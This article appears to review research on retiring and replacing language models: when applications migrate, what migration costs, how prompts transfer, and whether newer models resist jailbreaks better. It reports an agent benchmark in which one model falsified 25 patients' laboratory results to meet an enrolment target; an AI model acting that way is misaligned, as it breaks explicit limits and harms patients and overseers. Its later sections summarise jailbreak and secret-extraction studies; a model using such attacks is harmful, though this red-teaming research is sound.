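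These estimates depend heavily on one retirement. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing the Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, and only about 13% of migrations from it came late. (Kim's table has 14%.) The pattern is much weaker in the other retirements. In the four that OpenAI announced about six months ahead, 81% of commits came late, compared with 86% in Anthropic's six retirements. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo preview and GPT-4 vision preview had nearly identical notice, but their late shares were 59% and 97%. Among Anthropic's models, the one with the longest notice had the highest late share.

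The Assistants API was also unusual. Moving off it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name, and Kim points out that this may have encouraged planning. OpenAI closed it on 26 August 2026, only about a month before Kim stopped collecting commits. If its late migrations arrived at the same pace as in the other cases, Kim had seen only about a quarter of them, and the final late share would be nearer 40%. That would still be the lowest in the table, so a year's notice probably helps, but by less than the 14% suggests. The evidence that six months is much better than two is weak.

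Google first said it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash no earlier than a year after its release. It then set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and in early March postponed it to 1 June. Kim found 23 to 29 migrations a week from February to July, with a small dip after the postponement and no jump after the shutdown. After three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, there were 25 times the usual number of migrations in the first week.

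Kim infers that a provisional date produces neither a rush before the deadline nor a wave of repairs after it. But Google may have shut the model down gradually, or these projects may have depended on it less. The search method could also have hidden a jump in commits, because Kim kept only the first 200 to 300 results for each search period, which removes the most commits from the busiest periods. Kim says the Gemini commits were the most likely to exceed that limit.

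### What replaces the old model

Applications rarely switch to another developer when their model is retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to a different developer, and another 16% added a second developer's model alongside the first. Projects whose old model had broken were no more likely to switch than the others.

Most projects moved to the successor the developer recommended, which was not always a recent model. For example, applications on GPT-4 Turbo preview typically moved to GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. GPT-4o shuts down 294 days after GPT-4 Turbo preview, so these applications have to migrate again. Until they do, they lack the safety training of every model released after GPT-4o.

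Few programmers had prepared for a change of model. Most had written the model's name directly into the code. Only 3% of migrations were in projects that already sent their calls through an abstraction layer, software that lets a program change models in one place, and 70% of those migrations still came late.

Programmers named a dated snapshot, pinned for reproducibility, as the immediate cause of the trouble in only 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which the two coders agreed. This is a minimum, because the coders agreed less well on this point (kappa 0.62) and a programmer in a hurry may not mention why the name contained a date. Still, people seem to stay on an old version through neglect much more often than they pin it deliberately. The old model answers requests either way, but an owner who has forgotten about it might respond to a warning, while one who pinned it on purpose would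 want evidence that the new version works.

### Limits of counting commits

Each commit counts once in Kim's data, however many people use the application, so the 82% describes projects rather than traffic. It also covers only public code. Popular projects migrate as late as obscure ones, which suggests that neglected hobby projects don't explain the result, but a company with private code, a maintenance team and a contract may behave differently.

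Kim's searches miss projects that have no migration commit, such as an abandoned application that stopped working in April and stayed broken, or one whose owner changed the model on a settings page. The results probably also over-represent late migrations. Somebody repairing a failure tends to copy the failing name into the commit message, while somebody making a planned change may just write "update model", which the searches would miss.

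The most important limit is that Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement, so the data usually omit applications that moved as soon as a better model came out. The 82% describes only applications that were still on the old version when its retirement was announced, or shortly before.

### How quickly traffic moves to a new version

Traffic records include applications that move off a model early. Many of these records come from OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one API and charges a fee for each call. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on usage figures from OpenRouter's public pages and records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and one is affiliated with Amazon. Both companies sell access to models, and the paper includes a disclaimer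 that it does not necessarily reflect their views.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the word fragments that sellers use to count text), fell immediately. Within the 20 days that Demirer and colleagues plotted, the fall nearly matched the new model's growth. Use of other companies' models hardly changed, which fits Kim's finding that few applications switch to another developer's models.

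In Kim's data, by contrast, 91% of the migrations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet came after Anthropic shut it down in October 2025. Anthropic announced the retirement on 13 August, so Kim counted nothing from before 14 July. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for 140 days, and the customers who were quick to switch had already left. Both findings can be true because a large part of the traffic can move within weeks while many individual applications stay until the shutdown.

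How quickly applications move also depends on the type of customer. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent tokens. In programming, the most used model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, soon after each release. Customers also adopted new models quickly for legal work. But by December 2025, customers using models for trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their most used model.

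Even among OpenRouter's customers, demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude Sonnet 4 came out and took much of its traffic. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models differ in ways that benchmarks do not capture. The same pattern would also appear if some customers had not got round to switching.

The Azure records count firms instead of tokens, which makes them more comparable with Kim's projects. The share of firms using the two previously most popular models was flat until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, then dropped steeply. Most Azure firms use a single model in a given month, and most of those that use several send over 90% of their traffic to one.

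When total traffic grows quickly, an old model's share can fall sharply even if none of its customers leave. This makes OpenRouter's 2025 figures harder to interpret. The ten most used models in December handled about 60% of its traffic that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a leader early in the year, had a negligible share by December. Yet Kim still found projects moving off it every week the following summer, so some applications had continued to depend on it.

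*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracked OpenRouter customers grouped by the month they first used a model. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, and the figure was similar for those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that customers build the first model that solves their problem into their systems, and so have little reason to switch when newer models appear.

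These figures are a limited measure of migration. A customer who returned even once in the month counted as still active, and one who left may have gone to a newer version, to a competitor or nowhere. Google released Gemini 3 Pro preview in mid-November 2025, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had no direct successor for most of the five months. Continued use in that period shows little about how fast customers accept a new version.

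Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) had better data for this question in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. OpenRouter licensed them records of each anonymous user's daily spending on each model version from January 2024 to April 2026. These records could show when each customer left one version for the next, but they mainly used them to study share prices. They found that 70% of accounts used models from at least two providers. This is consistent with Kim's finding that 8% of migrations changed developer, because trying a second company's model is much easier than moving an application to it. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens processed worldwide and say that developers are probably over-represented among its users, which limits all of the OpenRouter results.

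### Models that nobody retires

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its developer cannot shut it down everywhere. Usage of old versions of these models shows how long customers keep using a version when no shutdown forces them to switch.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) analysed requests to open-weight models from October to December 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* They work for QingCheng.AI, whose AI Ping service collected the data. The paper also estimates savings from choosing automatically between sellers, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that sellers differ. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, counted together, still had the most requests, 32% of the total for the models shown, although V3.1 and V3.2 were available. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also kept a visible share after newer Qwen models came out.

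Li and colleagues suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a customer's tests, and warn that a single period cannot show how fast customers migrate. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) follows one platform over time. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more prominent later. The older DeepSeek models lost share without a forced retirement, but the decline took months.

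People who run models on their own computers may wait even longer. Some do this with a program called Ollama and leave their installations open to the internet, where researchers can find them. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of these installations over the 362 days to February 2026. From October 2025 onwards, a version of Ollama from 2024, 0.1.33, was the second or third most common, with 17,900 to 37,202 sightings a month. It predates the fix for a serious security flaw known as Probllama. The comparison with API customers is imperfect, because this is a version of the program and not of a model, and people who leave an installation open to the internet are unlikely to be careful about updates. But the scan shows that a version with a known fault can stay in use for more than a year when nothing switches it off.

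### Comparison with software libraries

Programmers are slow to update ordinary software components too. Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code written by others. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) uses the term "technical lag" for what happens when a project stays on an old version and misses new features and fixes. In the npm collection of JavaScript packages, *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network* (2018) found that 77% to 89% of new releases had the same lag as the release before, and only 11% to 21% reduced it. *An Empirical Study of Usages, Updates and Risks of Third-Party Libraries* (2020) found that only 23.1% of Java projects updated their libraries within 30 days on average, and 90 projects never updated any. Kim's late migrations fit this pattern, although a shutdown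 date limits how long a programmer can wait. Delay may also matter more for models. The 2020 study judged that 78.9% of the delayed updates did no harm, typically because the functions the program used had not changed. A customer who stays on an old model can't rely on that, because every request uses the old weights instead of the improved ones.

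## What a migration costs and what it breaks

The smallest migration changes only the model name in the code, and many applications needed little more. Kim counted the lines of code that each migration added and sorted the applications by how they use the model. About 78% only send a prompt and use the reply. Another 13% are agents, which let the model call tools such as a calendar or a search engine. About 8% use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the application finds relevant documents and sends them to the model with the question. The remaining 2% use fine-tuned models.

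| Type of application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added | Committed after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| RAG | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the customer has to repeat the training on the new model. But the 693-line figure comes from only 62 commits, and Kim sorted the applications automatically by the content of the code changes. In the smaller group of migrations that the two coders confirmed, the median was 7 added lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other types. The difference between simple and complex applications is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. Line counts also leave out the time teams spend testing.

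### Why a new name is often not enough

A newer model may reject settings that an application sends with each request. Kim found replacement models that rejected `max_tokens`, a limit on the length of the reply, or any `temperature` other than the default. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and programmers often set it low to get repeatable answers. If the model rejects a setting, the request fails even when the model's name is correct. About 7.5% of the commits mention changes to such settings.

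Other problems appear only when the new model answers. Many applications pass the reply to another program that can read only an exact format, such as XML. If the new model adds a polite opening sentence, that program may stop working. The new model may also interpret the prompt differently or refuse a request that the old model answered.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on eight tasks, including maths problems and sensitive questions. Some results improved and others got much worse, partly because the June version followed instructions less well.

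Few programmers in Kim's data seem to have checked for this. About 8% of the commits changed a prompt, 11% added a check to the code, and 4.5% of the commit messages mention testing the model's answers.

### Tursio's move off GPT-4

Tursio sells a search tool that turns a question in plain English into a database query. The company built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023, and each question leads to 33 model calls on average. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what Tursio did when OpenAI retired that model. OpenAI gave a year's notice in June 2024. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5 preview, which OpenAI deprecated in April 2025 with three months' notice, and then to GPT-4.1.

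Tursio had a large set of automatic tests, and GPT-4-32k passed all of them. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5 preview passed 97.3%. Even these small failure rates blocked the company's automatic release process.

Many of the failures involved behavior that GPT-4-32k had produced without instructions. For example, when a user asked how something changed "over time", GPT-4.1 often wrote a query that didn't sort the results by date. GPT-4.5 preview had further problems, such as adding remarks like "could not find" that Tursio's software could not read. The engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, which lengthened some from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

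The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that their method cuts this to a couple of weeks. They wrote 110 test questions based on customers' real queries, at three levels of difficulty. For each new model, the engineers run these questions, fix the prompts that fail using the developer's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the older tests as a final check. Some of the time saved probably comes from already having the test questions, though people still have to inspect new ones.

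Tursio's figures come from its own staff. Its engineers adjusted the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed the tests, then did the same with the new prompts for GPT-4.1, so the 100% pass rate shows little about questions outside the tests. Tursio will also have to repeat the work, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres, had a larger system to move. One of its products answers questions from a company's documents, mainly for staff who are talking to a customer. It handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions and ran on Claude 3 Haiku until that model approached its end of life. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, explain how they chose a replacement. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it has had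 to replace models roughly every 12 months. The selection had six steps:

1. List the models that pass Verint's internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
2. Drop any model that cannot keep to the required output format, in this case XML.
3. On each set of test questions, count the "I don't know" replies and compare correctness with the old model.
4. Drop any model that says "I don't know" significantly more often, responds more slowly or is measurably less correct.
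5. Check the writing style of the remaining models, and adjust the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose a combination that covers every region and every type of input.

Eleven models passed the first step. The second step removed both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B also had trouble with the format, but the team solved this by adding correctly formatted examples to the prompt.

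In the third step, Verint used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to grade thousands of answers. Such graders make mistakes, so three people first graded 146 answers by hand, without seeing the automatic grades. The team then compared several grading methods with the human judgements.

The best method checked each answer against the source documents instead of only against a stored correct answer. On Verint's internal test set, it accepted 37 of the 40 answers that people judged right, but also 5 of the 14 they judged wrong. Other methods did far worse. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several texts, the widely used faithfulness measure accepted about 80% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones.

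Casey and colleagues used these error rates to correct the automatic grades. Let *t* be the share of right answers the grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, an accepted answer is right with probability *t* / (*t* + *f*) and a rejected answer is right with probability (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t* − *f*). On the internal set, the estimates of *t* and *f* were 0.905 and 0.375, which give probabilities of about 71% and 13%. So if the grader accepts 10 percentage points more of one model's answers than another's, the estimated lead in right answers is only about 6 points.

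Because so few answers were graded by hand, *t* and *f* are uncertain. The team repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values for them, which produced a range for each difference between models. The next table shows the main results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | "I don't know", internal set | "I don't know", HotpotQA | Change in correctness, internal set (points) | Change in correctness, HotpotQA (points) |
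|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (old model) | 11.7% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3% | 8.0% | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | 3.5% | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 2.1% | 4.0% | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Amazon Nova Lite (dropped) | 4.3% | 10.5% | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files, which Qwen3-32B could not process. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most correct, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions that Casey and colleagues list. Qwen3-32B was available in all four and in the cheapest price group.

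The intervals are wide, and the tests were only in English although the product serves several languages. The paper's description of the internal set also seems incomplete. It reports 51 questions, but one model's "I don't know" rate was 1.06%, which requires at least 94 answers.

Because Verint left Anthropic's models altogether, this product's users will not get any safety training that Anthropic added between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They get whatever training Alibaba and Amazon gave their models. Verint uses checks on bias and privacy to decide which models can compete, then compares those models on correctness, speed and style, so a model gains no advantage in the comparisons by being safer in other ways.

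### Old prompts on new models

Verint also tested whether to rewrite its prompt, which was written for Claude 3 Haiku. The team produced five new versions for Nova 2 Lite: two by hand, one with Amazon's prompt optimiser and two with DSPy, an automatic search tool. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets. The version from Amazon's optimiser was 3.3 points worse on HotpotQA. One DSPy version was 8 points better on the internal set but no better on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt transferred surprisingly well.

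Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, reached a much less comfortable conclusion. They took the best prompt they could find for one model, used it unchanged on a second, and compared the result with the best prompt they could find for the second model. Their main example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

- A prompt for GPT-4o scored 92.27% on OpenAI's o3, while o3's own best prompt scored 98.37%, a loss of 6.1 points.
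- A prompt for GPT-5 scored 68.70% on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, against 79.47% for Llama's own, a loss of 10.8 points.
- A prompt for Llama scored 96.95% on GPT-5, against 99.39%, a loss of 2.4 points.

The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Verint first tested whether the new model with the old prompt beat the old model, and it did. Wang and colleagues measured how far the new model fell short of its own best result, and a customer can lose several points by that measure and still be better off than before. Wang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that unchanged prompts perform badly, because their paper presents a method for adapting prompts automatically and several of them work at the consulting firm Accenture.

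Verint's test of rewritten prompts was closer to what Wang and colleagues measured, and it still showed no clear gain. Its intervals reached roughly 3 to 5 points on either side, so it could have missed a loss of 2 or 3 points, but probably not one of 10 points on both test sets. The tasks also differ, because Verint's prompt mostly tells the model to answer from the documents supplied. That may depend less on a particular model's habits than writing code does.

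Other experiments suggest that losses are usually modest but hard to predict. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts between 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did the same with chess puzzles for 49 pairs of models. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

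*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found in tests that instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting needed adjustment. Both companies' experience fits this finding. Verint's prompt worked on new models once Qwen3-32B had examples of the format, and some of Tursio's worst failures were replies that its software could not read. A customer whose prompt has a strict output format should expect more work than one whose users read the answer directly.

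### Better averages that hide worse answers

A customer who compares only average scores may miss many of these changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test items from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (precise instructions about the form of a reply). Each model received each item 50 times, because the same model can answer an item correctly one time and wrongly the next.

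Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To check this method, they randomly shuffled the two models' results 1,000 times and found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
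| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
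| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, every upgrade made the model reliably worse on some questions, even in the six cases where the average rose. For a customer whose application depends on the kind of question that got worse, the upgrade is a regression. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so an application with mostly easy questions would probably see fewer changes.

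From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average IFBench score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points under looser grading, which ignores small differences in formatting. People reading the replies would hardly notice a decline, but a program that needs the exact format would fail more often.

Migration can also change the bill, since customers pay by the token. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on the mathematics test, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens than GPT-5.5 on IFBench.

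Testing for such regressions can require more than one answer per item from each model. When Xu and Wu kept only one, their method detected none of the 457 reliable changes. There is also no dependable way to predict which questions will be affected. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures such as the shift in the probability a model gives to an answer. No single measure worked for all the open-weight model upgrades it studied, which included Llama 3 to 3.1.

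### Safety improvements that fail a customer's tests

Customers usually judge a new model by comparing it with the old one. Casey and colleagues note that this makes migration easier than building a product from nothing, because the old model shows what quality is acceptable. But the comparison also makes the old model's faults part of the standard. Suppose a pharmacy chain tests a new model on 200 stored questions, and in five of them it refers the user to a pharmacist instead of suggesting a dose. The result is 97.5% agreement, and nobody can tell those five answers from formatting errors without reading them.

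Tursio's migration is an example of this conflict. Tripathi and colleagues say that GPT-4.1 puts more weight on following explicit instructions and makes fewer unsupported inferences, which reduces made-up answers. Tursio's prompts had relied on GPT-4 to infer missing details, so a change that makes the model more trustworthy for most users made the company's tests fail.

Verint's rules on "I don't know" replies show how a customer can penalise caution without intending to. The company prefers such a reply to a confident wrong answer, but the fourth step of its process drops a model that gives significantly more of these replies than the old one. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate model tested on HotpotQA, although it gave more "I don't know" replies than Claude 3 Haiku (8.0% against 5.5%). It passed the fourth step, but a stricter threshold would have removed it.

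Refusals seem to be a smaller problem in ordinary work. Xu and Wu found only 10 refusals, all on IFBench, in 135,000 responses, and counted each as a failure. Their questions were exam problems and formatting exercises, which give a model little reason to refuse. A security company asking about software flaws, or a clinic asking about overdoses, would probably see more refusals, and would have reason to stay on the older model if it answers legitimate questions that the newer one refuses.

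### How far cost explains delay

The work of changing code explains little of the delay that Kim found. Prompt-only applications needed a median of only six added lines, but 73% of their commits came after the shutdown, compared with 65% for fine-tuned applications and 58% for RAG. The effort of testing can't explain much of the delay either, since few of these projects show any sign of testing. Most of them probably waited because nobody was paying attention to the model or its retirement date.

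Migration takes substantial time for companies that do test. Tursio's first migration took about 60 days, the same as the notice Anthropic now gives, and a company with a dozen products has to repeat at least part of the work for each one. Such a company has a good reason to skip releases. At Tursio's later pace of about two weeks per migration, moving from GPT-5 through 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 would take about ten weeks, while jumping straight to 5.6 might take two.

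Skipping a release can also mean fewer changes in total. On Xu and Wu's mathematics test, 23% of items changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 and 24% from 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, but only 15% changed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because some changes cancelled out. A company that migrates once a year avoids several rounds of testing, but in the meantime its users go without any safety training the developer added in the releases it skipped.

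## Whether the newer version is safer

Migration delivers a safety fix only if the new version is safer than the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their newer models as safer, and several research groups have tested this by giving old and new versions the same prompts. Most tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

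A test through an API may measure the developer's filters on requests and answers as well as the model's weights. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, note that they could not see the moderation behind the APIs they tested. If a newer model does better only because of a filter, the developer could add the same filter to the old model without any migration. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running the weights themselves.

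### Resistance to jailbreaks over several generations

Newer models resist known attacks better than models from two or three years earlier. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published attack methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer fulfilled the harmful request with concrete, complete content. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. They also rarely succeeded on some small models, but only because those models could not follow the attackers' complicated instructions.

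*SoK* (2026), a survey of models released from 2023 to 2025, also found a large gap between earlier and recent generations. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an average rate of about 17%. Attacks that spread over several messages or combined several methods still succeeded more than half the time.

Tests that use published attacks favour newer models, because developers can train against those attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) instead used an automated search to find new attacks on each of four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Attacks that drew harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A new version can therefore block almost everything that worked on the old one and still have weaknesses of its own. The new attacks succeeded most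 often against Gemma 3 in all three runs of the experiment. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result does not fit a steady improvement in safety.

In the same study, counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have overstated the harm by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks on the model they were designed for, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from another generation.

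### Dated snapshots of the same model

Many customers make a smaller change, from one dated snapshot to the next. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) compared ten OpenAI snapshots in *Chasing Shadows*. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts per snapshot to extract it, across 16 types of attack. An attack counted as successful if the key appeared in the reply, so the score did not depend on anyone's judgement of harm.

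| Model | Snapshots, oldest first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2023, January 2024 | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023, June 2023 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023, January 2024, April 2024 | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024, August 2024, November 2024 | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, each new model leaked the key much less often. Updates within a model made less difference. With 1,000 attempts, chance could explain the changes within GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In GPT-4o, leaks fell from about ten to one after the first update. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaked the key more than three times as often after the January update.

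OpenAI released all of these models in 2023 and 2024 and has since retired most of them. The test also covers only one kind of safety, keeping a secret, and a model that does this well may still give harmful advice.

Evertz and colleagues also tested models as a safeguard. They rebuilt a published method that uses GPT-4 to detect hateful posts on X, and ran it on three OpenAI snapshots:

| Snapshot | Share of hateful posts caught | Share of flagged posts that were hateful |
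|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 62% | 88% |

The two newer snapshots had a higher threshold for calling a post hateful. GPT-4 classed a post insulting unvaccinated people as hate directed at a group, while GPT-4.1 classed it only as toxic. A forum that upgraded its filter from the first snapshot to the second would have missed 59% of hateful posts instead of 18%. Evertz and colleagues think a better prompt could probably correct this. But the operator would first have to test the new version and notice the change.

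### Two generations of models that accept images

Ford and colleagues at the data company Appen ran the most direct comparison of successive commercial models. They first tested four models that accept both text and images, then gave the same prompts to a later model from each developer.

Twenty-six professional testers wrote the 726 prompts, which asked for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. People rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings.

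| Older and newer model | All prompts | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 9%, 27% | 30%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 5%, 19% | 12%, 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 61%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 47%, 35% | 31%, 33% |

Attack success rose overall for the GPT and Claude models and fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen. The GPT increase came entirely from prompts with images, since GPT-5 resisted text-only attacks slightly better than GPT-4o. Claude became more vulnerable to both kinds of prompt but still had the lowest overall attack success rate in each phase.

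The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The figures above come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives much lower rates for two of the older models, under 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Using the lower rates would make both increases larger. Also, 17 people rated the first phase and 12 rated the second. A stricter second group could have raised the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it should also have raised those of Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, which fell. The difference in direction between the families is therefore more believable than any single percentage.

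Part of the increase probably comes from the newer models answering more prompts. Ford and colleagues report that the newer GPT and Claude versions refused outright much less often than their predecessors. A model that refused every prompt would score perfectly on this test but be useless to customers.

Some of the pairs do not compare a version a customer might have pinned with its direct successor. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus.

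*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which appears to be a follow-up, tested the four newer models in US English and Mexican Spanish. The model families ranked in the same order as in the earlier generation, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant and Pixtral Large the least. The prompt explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model, so another set of 726 prompts could give noticeably different rates. The study also warns against treating results in English as a measure of a model's overall safety.

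### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three more recent models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used another language model with its refusals removed to write the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

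All three models faced two kinds of attack. In one, the attacking model kept rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers. In the other, it made a single attempt to persuade the target.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, so some of the difference may come from a stronger attacker.

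Fable 5's good result is also partly due to refusals. It replied to 56% of the rewritten prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered prompts, the success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Refusals do not explain the gap on persuasion, where the rates among answered prompts were 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

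The models also failed on different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as malware, where both Fable models gave almost no harmful help. Fable 5.1 was weak on white-collar crime and on psychological manipulation, where 46% of the persuasive attempts succeeded. Fable 5 did worse than the other two on misinformation. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would therefore make a programming assistant safer but might not do the same for a companion app.

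### Agents under pressure to reach a target

Jailbreak tests simulate a hostile user. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether a model breaks rules when an ordinary user sets a demanding target. In each of their 40 scenarios, the model works as an agent on a simulated computer, with instructions that include ethical or legal limits. In one scenario, the agent has to invite 50 patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25.

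Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the result and one that only describes the reward for reaching it. Four language models scored every run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the score reached 3.

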